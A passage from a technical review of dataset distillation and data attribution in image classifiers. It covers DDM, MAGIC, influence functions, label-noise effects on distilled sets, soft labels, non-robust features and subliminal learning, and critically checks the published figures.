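The effects add up to trained weights of (0.8, 0.6) and a score of 1.0. A perfect synthetic image for the yellow cars would move the weights by (−0.6, −0.2) and lower the score to 0, so the yellow cars contributed 1.0. Removing the trucks raises the score, so their attribution is negative. The fitted function is $1.0\,p_1+0.6\,p_2-0.6\,p_3$, and under DDM the yellow cars would be the cluster most responsible for the answer.

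Actually retraining the model without the yellow cars could give a different result. The model would fit the other cars less well at first, so they would change the weights more, perhaps by (0.6, 0.1) instead of (0.3, 0). The weights would end at (0.5, 0.5) and the score at 0.5, so the true effect would be half the estimate. Ye and colleagues' derivation leaves this out because it assumes that the remaining clusters have the same gradients as before.

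A second source of error is the distance $D$. Most of the experiments use the cosine distance, which ignores gradient lengths, so the loss doesn't make a synthetic image push exactly as far as its cluster did. If the image for the other cars pushed three times too far, by (−0.9, 0), the score would fall to −0.8. Under DDM, the other cars would then get an attribution of 1.8 and wrongly appear to be the main cause.

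The images do seem to push too far. When Ye and colleagues used the synthetic images to reverse all of a network's training on MNIST, its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 0.6%. Before training, it had scored 12.5%, about what guessing gives. A network needs information about the digits to be wrong so much more often than it would be by guessing, so this one had not forgotten them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after the reversal was 15.5%, much closer to the untrained network's 12.6%.

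### Synthetic images with nothing to see

Nobody can explain a prediction by looking at these synthetic images. They start as real pictures, but the finished images for MNIST and CIFAR-100 show only indistinct patterns, and those for Tiny ImageNet contain no recognisable objects. Ye and colleagues made images from the same data by ordinary gradient matching, and these kept visible features of the training pictures, especially for digits. The researchers present the difference as an advantage for privacy.

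The synthetic images probably lack visible content because their gradients are reversed. In a linear classifier, the gradient is proportional to the image's features, so a synthetic image with the same label as its cluster can reverse the cluster's gradient only if its features point the opposite way, as in a photographic negative. In a deep network, the image has to reverse the gradients of all the layers together, and the result need not be recognisable, even as a negative.

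DDM therefore uses its synthetic images only to estimate a number for each cluster of real photographs, and a person then looks at the cluster with the highest number. The person can understand each photograph, but still has to work out what several hundred of them have in common and which of those shared features affected the prediction.

### Tests on single predictions

Ye and colleagues chose 20 test images at random and used each method to identify the most influential cluster for each image. They then trained a new network from scratch without that cluster. The score is $100\,\|y^{u}-\tilde y\|^2$, averaged over the 20 images, where $\tilde y$ is the original network's output for the test image and $y^{u}$ is the new network's. A higher score means that removing the identified clusters changed the predictions more.

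| How the cluster was chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Greatest visual similarity | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Scaleup, a faster version of influence functions | 10.4 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| DDM with ordinary gradient matching | 10.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| DDM | 10.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Actual retraining is the right standard for judging these methods, and DDM scored highest or tied for highest on every dataset. Visual similarity did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the weak link between similarity and influence for distilled images.

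If the outputs are class probabilities and one class gains exactly what another loses, DDM's score of 6.8 corresponds to a shift of about 18 percentage points. The clusters found by influence functions correspond to a shift of about 17 points, and random clusters to about 12. The gap between 17 and 18 points could easily be chance, since there were only 20 test images and no measure of spread. DDM's advantage is larger on CIFAR-100, where its score is twice that of the original influence functions.

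The 12 points for random clusters look large for 1% of the data, and some of that may be chance variation between training runs. Retraining on the full data and computing the same score would show how much is chance, but Ye and colleagues don't report this.

The score also doesn't check whether $W$ predicted the size of the change, whether the other 99 clusters are in the right order, or whether the prediction became better or worse. A second measure, the loss on the right answer after the cluster's removal, covers the last of these. On CIFAR-10 this loss was 0.81 for clusters that DDM chose in order to raise it and 0.34 for random ones, so DDM can find data that help a prediction. To explain a mistake, DDM would have to find a cluster whose removal corrects the answer. The CIFAR-10 network was 85% accurate, so only about three of the 20 test images would have been mistakes.

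Grouping the data into 100 clusters makes exact answers feasible. Training 100 networks, each without one cluster, would take five to eight hours with the network that Ilyas and Engstrom used. The same 100 networks would serve for every test image, and their results would give the highest score any method could achieve. Much of the time saved comes from the clustering rather than from the synthetic images. The synthetic images save more time when there are 1,000 clusters, as for CIFAR-100, or when the experimenter wants to remove many combinations of clusters.

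### Removing the worst training data from MNIST

Ye and colleagues also used DDM to look for training data that make a network worse in general. According to the supplement to *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching*, they set aside part of the training data as a validation set and ranked the clusters by their effect on the validation loss. They then removed the lowest-ranked data and measured the following accuracies, in per cent.

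| Share of MNIST removed | 0% | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.7 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 74.6 | 65.9 |
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | 95.7 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| DDM | 95.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 85.4 | 79.3 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that DDM detects low-quality data because accuracy rose after they removed 10% of the data. The gain was 0.2 percentage points, or 20 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.5 points after removing 1%. For an accuracy near 96%, the sampling error on 10,000 digits is about 0.2 points, and differences between training runs add to it. The paper gives no error bars, so the test doesn't establish that removing the data helped.

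DDM's lead over random removal is much larger, at 10.8 points when 20% of the data are gone, mainly because random removal did so badly. That result is hard to believe. MNIST still has 48,000 images after losing 20%. Zhao and colleagues reached 64.9% in 2020 with ten real images, one per digit, yet a network trained on 30,000 images in this experiment scored only 65.9%.

Neither the paper nor its supplement explains these figures. Removing whole classes doesn't fit them, because a network trained without one of the ten digits could reach only about 90% accuracy, and without five of them about 50%, whereas the reported accuracies are 92.8% and 65.9%. Shorter training isn't a convincing explanation either, because a fifth fewer images would hardly lower accuracy by 21 points.

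Another possibility is that the networks in this test were fine-tuned on the synthetic images instead of being retrained, which can lower accuracy much further than forgetting would. Accuracy would then fall steadily as more clusters were removed, towards the 0.6% that Ye and colleagues found for full reversal. This is a guess, since they describe the test as deleting training data. If it is right, the table mostly measures the damage done by the synthetic images, not the quality of the digits.

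Another test in the supplement has the same oddity. Ye and colleagues added random noise to 20% of the training images in an unnamed dataset. Accuracy was 78.4% before any data was removed, 82.0% after removing the 10% that DDM chose, and 79.3% after removing 20%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 70.5%. The gain of 3.6 points is larger than on MNIST, but Ye and colleagues again report no measure of spread.

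DDM can isolate harmful images only if the clustering has already grouped them together. If the noisy images are spread evenly, a cluster of 500 contains about 100 of them, and removing it also discards about 400 good images.

### Tracing predictions through the real data

Later methods use neither synthetic images nor clusters. MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by differentiating the loss on a test image, back through every step of training, with respect to the weight of each real training image. The first distillation method also differentiated through every training step, but with respect to the pixels of synthetic images. MAGIC keeps the network's initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so its result applies to one particular trained network.

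Ilyas and Engstrom test their estimates more strictly than Ye and colleagues do. They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training data. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true losses on a test image across these runs. On CIFAR-10, their method, MAGIC, scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The correlation falls as more data are removed because the estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear effect.

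*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten random seeds and 500 test images. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed, which largely confirms the 2025 result. Its main drawback is that each test image takes as long as three to five training runs. The paper reduces this time by computing influences for well-chosen mixtures of test images. With a fifth of the computation, this method scored 0.45, compared with 0.34 for computing exact influences for only a fifth of the images and estimating the rest from those.

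DDM has no published score on this measure, so it can't yet be compared directly with MAGIC. The easiest way to compare them would be to add up MAGIC's influences within each of DDM's 100 clusters and check which method more often identifies the cluster that matters most after retraining.

MAGIC might score below 0.91 in that test. A cluster is as large as the random subsets, but its images resemble one another, and adding up separate influences works poorly for such groups. Heo and colleagues checked this by retraining without groups of similar images in six combinations of dataset and model. Ordinary influence functions ranked the groups well on MNIST, but on the harder datasets the correlation was close to zero. Accounting for interactions within the group raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

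Variation within a group can also make estimates less accurate. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the usual estimate in effect replaces a group with a single representative, and that its error tends to grow with the variation this leaves out. Splitting the group into several clusters and adjusting the weight of each improved the predictions, although they measured this against a mathematical substitute for retraining. The finding also matters for DDM, because DDM represents about 500 photographs with one synthetic image.

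A method may not need to estimate influence to find harmful data. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) note that only the last factor in the influence formula, the gradient for the training item, differs from item to item. They look for the few items with unusual gradients, since most training items help, then remove the most unusual 5% and retrain. The table gives accuracy over five runs on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabeled about 40% of the training images.

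| How the removed images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 82.27 ± 0.37 | 57.36 ± 0.43 |
| Low confidence in the given label | 83.65 ± 0.21 | 60.51 ± 0.51 |
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.48 ± 0.29 |
| Large gradient, sum of absolute values | 84.20 ± 0.19 | 60.32 ± 0.42 |
| Large gradient, Euclidean length | 82.99 ± 0.54 | 61.40 ± 0.22 |
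| Outlier detection by isolation forest | 83.72 ± 0.18 | 60.99 ± 0.27 |

These gains, of up to 1.9 and 4.0 points, are large compared with the spread between runs, unlike DDM's gain on MNIST. But MNIST has far fewer errors to remove, so the comparison is not entirely fair to DDM. Most of the improvement comes from the simplest method, which removes images whose given label has a low probability under the network. The better of the two measures of gradient size differs between the datasets, so a user couldn't know in advance which would work better.

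Outlier detection can identify images that are likely to be harmful, but not which predictions they harmed. Influence functions can link a prediction to the training images that affected it. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses them to trace individual mistakes to real training images, after some labels had been deliberately flipped. For one misread MNIST digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels, and a person can see at once that those labels are wrong. For a misclassified chest X-ray, three of the ten had flipped labels. The paper reports this as more than chance would produce, but with 20% of labels flipped, ten randomly chosen images would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time.

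## Mislabelled training images: which errors reach the distilled set

Influence functions can trace a classifier's mistake to real photographs with plainly wrong labels, but someone still has to search the whole training set. A distilled set would shorten the search if wrong labels visibly affected its few images. That depends mainly on whether the labelling errors follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

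A random, or symmetric, error replaces the right label with one of the other classes, each equally likely. If $\tau$ is the error rate and $C$ the number of classes, each wrong label has a probability of $\tau/(C-1)$, which is about 2.2% for ten classes and an error rate of 20%. A systematic, or asymmetric, error favours particular mistakes, usually between classes that look alike. In the usual version for CIFAR-10, some trucks are labelled "car", some birds "plane", some deer "horse", some cats "dog" and some dogs "cat".

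The pattern matters when gradients are averaged. Suppose 100 photographs of trucks have the same features $\phi$, and an untrained linear classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. If $n_k$ of the photographs have label $k$, then by the gradient formula for a linear probe, the gradients of all 100 photographs for row $k$ sum to $(10-n_k)\phi$. The table gives the coefficient of $\phi$.

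| Labels of the 100 trucks | Truck row | Car row | Each of the other eight rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −90 | +10 | +10 |
| 20 scattered evenly over nine classes | −70 | +7.8 | +7.8 |
| 20 moved to "car" | −70 | −10 | +10 |

A negative number means that training raises a truck's score for that class. Scattered errors shrink every entry by the same factor, 7/9, and leave the direction unchanged, so a method that compares only directions can't distinguish this gradient from the correct one. When all 20 wrong labels are "car", the entry for cars changes sign, and training raises the car score of every truck. The cosine between this gradient and the correct one is still 0.97, so most of the useful signal remains, but averaging over more trucks doesn't remove the error.

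Distribution matching compares average features, and the result is similar. Suppose each class has 100 photographs. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the photographs labelled "car" are 80 cars and about two from each other class, and the distinctive features of those other classes largely cancel out in the average. If the only errors are 20 trucks labelled "car", the group contains 100 cars and 20 trucks, so trucks contribute a sixth of the average.

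The gradient calculation describes the start of training. Once the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 for every truck, the 80 correct labels contribute only 0.8 in total to the truck row, while the 20 wrong ones contribute 19.8. A set distilled to match late training could therefore also encode random errors.

### Accuracy with wrong labels

In *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded that distillation removes random label errors but absorbs systematic ones. They tested three methods: DATM, the trajectory-matching method that Guo, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023; DANCE, a form of distribution matching; and RCIG, which optimises the images through the outcome of training. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with random errors at rates from 20% to 80%, and the two CIFAR collections with systematic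 errors.

They published their accuracies only as graphs, but *Robust Trajectory Distillation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives exact figures for the same three methods. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training set | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Systematic, 20% | Systematic, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
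| All photographs, with errors | 76.1 | 66.2 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| RCIG, 50 images per class | 71.5 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 63.1 |
| DANCE, 50 images per class | 71.9 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| DATM, 50 images per class | 71.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| DATM, 1,000 images per class | 81.9 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 71.4 |

With 1,000 images per class and 40% random errors, a model trained on the DATM set was 10.5 points more accurate than one trained on the full data. With systematic errors, the advantage was 0.3 points or less, about the size of the spread between runs. The random and systematic columns aren't directly comparable, because the systematic rule changes labels in only five of the ten classes. If the rate applies within those classes, a systematic rate of 40% means a fifth of all labels are wrong.

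The follow-up weakens some of the 2024 claims. Cheng and colleagues reported that fewer than 50 distilled images per class beat the full data at 20% random errors, but in the later figures none of the three methods does so even with 50. The pattern is also less clear on CIFAR-100, where 100 DATM images per class beat the full data by 3 to 4 points despite systematic errors. But at a 40% error rate they reached only 36.0% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for training on the full data with correct labels.

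Distillation also doesn't remove all the harm from random errors. At an error rate of 40%, DATM's accuracy with 1,000 images per class is still about 9 points lower than with correct labels. The gain over training on the full data may come mostly from avoiding late training, when networks memorise individual photographs. Stopping ordinary training on the real photographs early might work equally well, but neither paper makes that comparison.

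Human mistakes fall between the two types. For CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training photograph. One version uses a wrong label wherever anyone gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong. Training on 1,000 DATM images per class from that version gave 75.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the full data. When the label was decided by majority vote, only 9% were wrong and the advantage shrank to half a point. For CIFAR-100N, a similar collection with 40% errors, Cheng and colleagues reported that all three methods beat the full data with fewer than ten images per class, but in the 2026 figures all three were still behind it with 50.

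Other groups found more damage from random errors. Kim and Song (2025), in *Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used a deeper network, ResNet-18, and ten images per class. Random errors in 40% of the labels reduced DATM's accuracy from 42.7% to 23.8%, and systematic errors reduced it to 24.2%. Training on the full data with the same random errors gave 64.8%, so distillation did not remedy the errors here.

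The effect of the distilled set's size is also unsettled. In *Trust-Aware Diversion for Data-Effective Distillation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that with 40% random errors, DATM lost 4.0 points at one image per class and 14.6 points at 50. With systematic errors, it lost 8.2 and 21.1 points. They attribute the greater losses in larger sets to the fact that these sets match later training, where wrong labels have more influence. But in Chen and colleagues' results, random errors lead to a loss of about 9 points at 10, 50 and 1,000 images per class.

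### What the images reveal about the labels

Cheng and colleagues show the CIFAR-10 images that DATM made with one image per class, and observe that they keep the distinguishing features of their classes even at high rates of random label error. A viewer would have no reason to suspect that many of the training labels were wrong, so a clean-looking distilled set is no evidence that the data are clean. Patterns deliberately planted in the training data can also survive distillation without being visible.

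Cheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy could reveal the error rate instead. If a distilled set with $n$ images per class is as accurate as the full data $T$, they infer that, with high probability,

$$\tau\ \ge\ 1-\frac{C\,n}{|T|}.$$

Published results contradict this formula. With 20% random label errors, DATM outperformed the full data at 500 images per class. That is 5,000 of the 50,000 images, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 90%. On the standard CIFAR-10 labels, DATM matched the full data at 1,000 images per class, which would mean that at least 80% of those labels are wrong. The formula assumes that a distilled image holds no more information than one correctly labelled photograph, but distillation is designed to make it hold more.

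Systematic labelling errors can be visible in the distilled images. Kim and Song gave 40% of the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class the label of the next class, so that some frogs were labelled as horses and some horses as ships. When they distilled this dataset with Acc-DD, a gradient-matching method, some of the distilled ships had what looked like horses' legs, and some of the distilled horses had features of frogs. This fits the calculation above, since four in ten of the photographs labelled "ship" showed a horse.

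Kim and Song knew which classes they had mixed, and did not test whether someone else would notice. A person who noticed the legs would learn that there were horses among the ships, but not which of the 5,000 photographs labelled "ship" were the roughly 2,000 horses. Looking at real photographs would reveal the problem faster, because a random sample of 20 "ships" would contain about eight horses. A distilled image would be more useful for a rarer error that a small sample could miss. Distillation can exaggerate a bias, as it did with the coloured digits, but Kim and Song show images only for the 40% rate, so it is unclear whether a rarer error would be visible.

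### Methods that weight the real photographs

A method has to score each training image to identify the faulty ones. Some recent distillation methods do this to keep bad data out of the distilled set, and a person could also use the scores to decide which images to check.

Trust-Aware Diversion, by Wu and colleagues, relies on networks usually fitting correct labels first, which leaves wrong ones with a higher loss. It models the losses as a mixture of two bell curves and calculates the probability $w_i$ that photograph $i$ belongs to the low-loss group. A photograph is trusted if $w_i$ is at least the average for its class, and only trusted photographs shape the training path that the distilled images must match.

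The method then makes a preliminary distilled set from early training, when wrong labels have had little effect. It measures how far each trusted photograph is from each class's distilled images in the feature space of a separate network. It uses these distances to choose the most reliable photographs as references for relabelling the untrusted ones.

With 50 images per class and 40% systematic errors, sorting alone raised DATM's accuracy from 55.0% to 65.1%, and the complete method reached 70.7%. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the untrusted photographs had wrong labels. Some must have been labelled correctly, because the threshold is an average. In an error-free class with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the third photograph would still be untrusted, so a list of untrusted photographs does not by itself show that a dataset contains errors.

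Robust trajectory distillation, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives each photograph a weight instead of sorting it into one of two groups. Part of the weight depends on when the network first classifies the photograph according to its label, $t_{\text{learn}}$, and when it later gets it wrong again, $t_{\text{forget}}$. The score for difficulty is

$$s=0.6\,\frac{t_{\text{learn}}}{\max t_{\text{learn}}}+0.4\left(1-\frac{t_{\text{forget}}}{\max t_{\text{forget}}}\right),$$

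and the weight is $1-s$. If both maxima are 50 passes through the data, a photograph learned at pass 2 and forgotten at pass 50 has a weight of 0.98. One learned at pass 40 and forgotten at pass 45 has a weight of 0.48. The other part of the weight measures how well the label agrees with the network's predictions for the ten most similar photographs, and it counts for more as training continues.

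Neighbours are a good check on random errors but may miss systematic ones. If one truck has the label "frog", the network will probably classify most similar photographs as trucks. If many trucks have the label "car", the network may have learned to call similar trucks cars, which would seem to confirm the wrong label. The results are consistent with this. With 50 images per class and a 40% error rate, weighting alone improved accuracy by 3.9 points for random errors and 1.8 points for systematic ones.

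Chen and colleagues did not check whether the photographs with low weights had wrong labels either, and they acknowledge that the forgetting score also lowers the weight of photographs that are merely hard to learn. A later step fine-tunes the network on the 60% of photographs rated most reliable. When 20% of labels are wrong, this step must exclude at least a quarter of the correctly labelled photographs.

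*Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) weights each real photograph according to its influence, an estimate of how the mismatch between real and synthetic data would change if that photograph counted slightly more. The weights are proportional to $e^{I_i/\rho}$, where $I_i$ is the photograph's influence score and the experimenter chooses $\rho$. A photograph that scores 2 counts about seven times as much as one that scores 0 when $\rho=1$, but only 1.2 times as much when $\rho=10$. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, the weights raised the accuracy of the original gradient matching method from 44.9% to 52.8%. Two newer methods gained between 0.4 and 1.6 points across the datasets tested.

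This method often gives low weights to photographs that have no faults. Among the low-scoring planes in CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues found blurred and partial views, but also many ordinary airliners, which add little because the dataset already has so many. Bombers, fighters and helicopters scored highly. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of the photographs before distillation worked less well than keeping them with low weights, so they evidently still had some value. Deng and colleagues used standard datasets without adding label errors, and did not check whether low-scoring photographs had wrong labels.

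Influence matching, despite its name, does not rank real photographs. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* estimates how the final weights of a network would shift if the real data were removed, and how they would shift if the synthetic data were added. It then adjusts the synthetic set $S$ to make the two shifts cancel out:

$$\min_S\big\|\mathcal I_{-T}+\mathcal I_{+S}\big\|.$$

The same estimate could be made for a single photograph, but it would list changes to the network's weights without showing whether they were harmful. The paper does not test the method with wrong labels. Because the method aims to reproduce the final result of training on the real data, it would probably reproduce the effects of wrong labels too.

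Kim and Song did check their sorting against the true labels. Their method also separates photographs by loss, but it adds up each photograph's loss over many passes. They report in their supplement that, with 40% systematic errors, the method classed about 32,000 of the 50,000 photographs as clean and set aside the rest. About 82% of the photographs classed as clean had correct labels.

These figures indicate how useful the rejected group would be to someone looking for errors. About 20,000 labels were wrong, and some 5,800 of those were in the "clean" group, so about 14,200 were among the 18,000 rejected photographs. Nearly four fifths of the rejected photographs therefore had wrong labels, compared with two fifths of the whole collection, and the method caught about 70% of all the errors. It also relabelled around 12,000 of the rejected photographs, about 82% of them correctly.

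This list is useful, but it comes from the losses of a network trained on the real photographs, and nobody has to look at a distilled image to get it. Direct detection of mislabelled data works in much the same way without distillation. Researchers could test whether distillation adds anything by comparing lists made with and without the distilled images that Trust-Aware Diversion uses as references. Wu and colleagues changed the labels on purpose, so they know which photographs belong on the list.

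## Training images that do not show what they teach

Labels can shape what a model learns from a distilled set as much as the images do, even when none of the labels is wrong. In *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024) built small training sets from real ImageNet-1K photographs chosen at random. They gave each photograph a soft label from a network already trained on the full data. New networks trained on these sets were about as accurate as those trained on images from SRe2L, then the only distillation method that worked on ImageNet-1K at full resolution.

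### Random photographs with soft labels

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student in per cent.

| Images per class | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs, hard labels | 0.6 | 3.9 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 37.8 |
| Random photographs, one soft label each | 6.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| Random photographs, 300 soft labels each | 1.6 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
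| SRe2L images, 300 soft labels each | 2.9 | 21.3 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

Soft labels raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on ten random photographs per class from 3.9% to 23.9%. SRe2L stores 300 soft labels for each image, one for every cropped and mixed copy used in training. Training on random photographs with the same kind of labels gave higher accuracy than training on SRe2L images at every dataset size except one image per class.

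Distillation did better on small datasets. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, a version of BPTT that learns images and labels together reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for random photographs with soft labels. With 50 images per class, the figures were 75.3% and 62.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, random photographs were already ahead at ten images per class, with 27.2% against 24.4%.

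### How a soft label describes classes that are not in the picture

A soft label records how strongly the teacher associates a picture with every class, so it also contains information about classes the picture does not show. For example, an invented teacher scores three animals using two features, horse-like shape and stripes, with weights (2, −1) for horse, (−1, 2) for tiger and (1.5, 1.5) for zebra. A picture of a horse has features (1, 0), so its scores are 2, −1 and 1.5, which give probabilities of 60% for horse, 3% for tiger and 37% for zebra. A picture of a tiger has features (0, 1), which give probabilities of 3%, 60% and 37%.

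A linear student that starts from zero weights and fits these two labels exactly ends up with the same differences between class scores as the teacher. For a picture of a zebra, with features (1, 1), it assigns "zebra" a probability of 79%, although neither training picture showed one. Training on the same two pictures with hard labels would make "zebra" the least likely class.

Qin and colleagues found a similar effect on Tiny ImageNet. They removed every picture of one class from the training set but left that class's probabilities in the labels of the other pictures. Accuracy on the missing class fell only a little. They then kept the class's pictures and their full soft labels, but set its probability to zero in the labels of all other pictures. Accuracy on the class fell to 0% with one image per class, and began to catch up only at 50 per class. The second test may exaggerate the effect,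 because the other 199 classes kept their soft labels and so had an advantage over the one being tested.

How well soft labels work depends on which class gets which probability. Swapping one of a label's highest probabilities with its lowest reduced accuracy considerably, so soft labels don't work merely by making the student less confident.

The most useful label may not give the highest probability to the class in the picture. With one image per class, the best labels came from a teacher stopped after 11 passes through the data. For one photograph of a German shepherd, this teacher gave its highest probability, 2%, to "bison", which nobody could guess by looking at the photograph.

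A distilled set with soft labels therefore can't be explained from its pictures alone. Qin and colleagues trained students on six random selections of ten photographs per class from Tiny ImageNet, and the students' accuracies all fell between 26.6% and 27.3%. A viewer might draw a different conclusion from each selection about what the classifier learned. Labels can also pass on a shortcut. If a teacher associates grass with bulldogs, its soft label for a corgi on a lawn will give "bulldog" a high probability, and the student may learn the association from a picture with no bulldog in it. In the least-squares example, which was the extreme case, the targets alone determined the model.

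In principle, a person could also read the labels. This is practical for CIFAR-10 with one soft label per image, because each label is only ten numbers, but the labels for ImageNet-1K contain far too much data to read. *Hard Labels In!* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one distilled set has 750 MB of images and 28.33 GB of soft labels, about 38 times as much.

### Later comparisons of hard and soft labels

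Later studies confirmed the main result and extended it to newer methods. *DD-Ranking* (2025) compared images distilled by seven methods on ImageNet-1K with random photographs that had the same kind of soft labels. With 10 or 50 images per class, all seven methods did worse than the photographs. Even a student trained on pure noise scored well above chance when a teacher had labelled the images.

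Dey and colleagues measured how much the choice of pictures matters under different labels. The table gives their results, in per cent, for 50 images per class on ImageNet-1K. Training on the full data for the same number of steps gave 62.5%.

| Training pictures | Hard labels | One soft label each | Many soft labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L images | 9.8 | 27.6 | 52.6 |
| RDED images | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
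| Random photographs | 28.5 | 48.5 | 58.1 |
| Hardest photographs | 7.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Photographs of the best difficulty | 38.1 | 48.8 | 59.2 |

With hard labels, the best selection of real photographs beat the hardest selection by 31 points in accuracy. The difference shrank to about 5 points with one soft label per picture and to 1 point with many. Dey and colleagues recommend against judging distillation methods with many soft labels per picture, because almost any reasonable set of pictures then gives nearly the same accuracy.

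Soft labels nevertheless remain common. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) uses them by default because they matched or beat hard labels at every size tested. *Hard Labels In!* brings hard labels back for the middle part of training, to correct errors that arise when only a few soft labels can be stored. A soft label describes one crop of a picture, and a crop of a cat may look like a rabbit. With 50 images per class and one soft label for each, adding hard labels raised ImageNet-1K accuracy from 18.7% to 36.9%. But soft labels were still needed at the end of training. With ten images per class, accuracy was 35.6% when training returned to soft labels at the end and 14.2% when it ended with hard labels.

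### Photographs that seem to have the wrong label

A hard label contains only the name of a class, so whatever else a model learns must come from the pixels. It may still be something that nobody can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built CIFAR-10 training sets in which the photographs appear to have the wrong labels. They made each training item as follows:

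1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the changed photograph "cat".

To a person, the result looks like a photograph of a dog with the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers only on such images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the target classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

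In a second version, every class had one fixed target, so all dogs might be labeled "cats". A classifier that relied on what people see would call the dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero. The actual accuracy was 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The second version also answers the objection that the small changes in the first may have added some visible signs of the target class. Gabriel Goh found that such signs could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets, the visible content of the photographs would lead a classifier to the wrong answer.

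Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to destroy. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst possible small change $\delta$ to the picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

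The new training sets contain features that meet the first condition but not the second.

An invisible pattern can be informative because many weak signals add up. Suppose that in small photographs of cats, each of the 3,072 colour values averages 0.01 above or below its usual level, in a fixed pattern, and that the pattern is reversed for dogs. If each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, guessing the animal from a single value is right only 52% of the time. A better guess uses the sum of all the values' differences from their usual levels, with the sign flipped wherever the cat pattern is below the usual level. This sum averages 30.7 for cats and −30.7 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 11.1, so its sign gives the right animal 99.7% of the time. Yet changing every value by 0.02, which is hard to see, turns the cat pattern into the dog pattern. Pixels in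 real photographs are not independent, so real patterns are more complicated.

Not every small change that fools a classifier contains a predictive pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. When a change does contain such a pattern, people can sometimes see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of the images.

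### A digit classifier trained on noise

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an experiment on what they called subliminal learning, in which the training images and labels were both unrelated to the task. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

The teacher and student networks each have 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains on 60,000 images of random noise to reproduce the teacher's three meaningless outputs. Its training data includes no digits, digit labels or digit outputs from the teacher. The student's accuracy on real test digits averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs. This agrees with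 the original result, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives as over 50%.

The student can learn this way because all 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Suppose that learning the digits moved the teacher's weights by $\Delta$, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the three extra outputs with respect to the weights. On a noise image, these outputs then differ between teacher and student by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

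$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^{2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

The student's first step therefore can't go against the direction the teacher took. If the teacher had taken a single small step to improve its digit classification, the student's step would also improve the student's digit classification or leave it unchanged.

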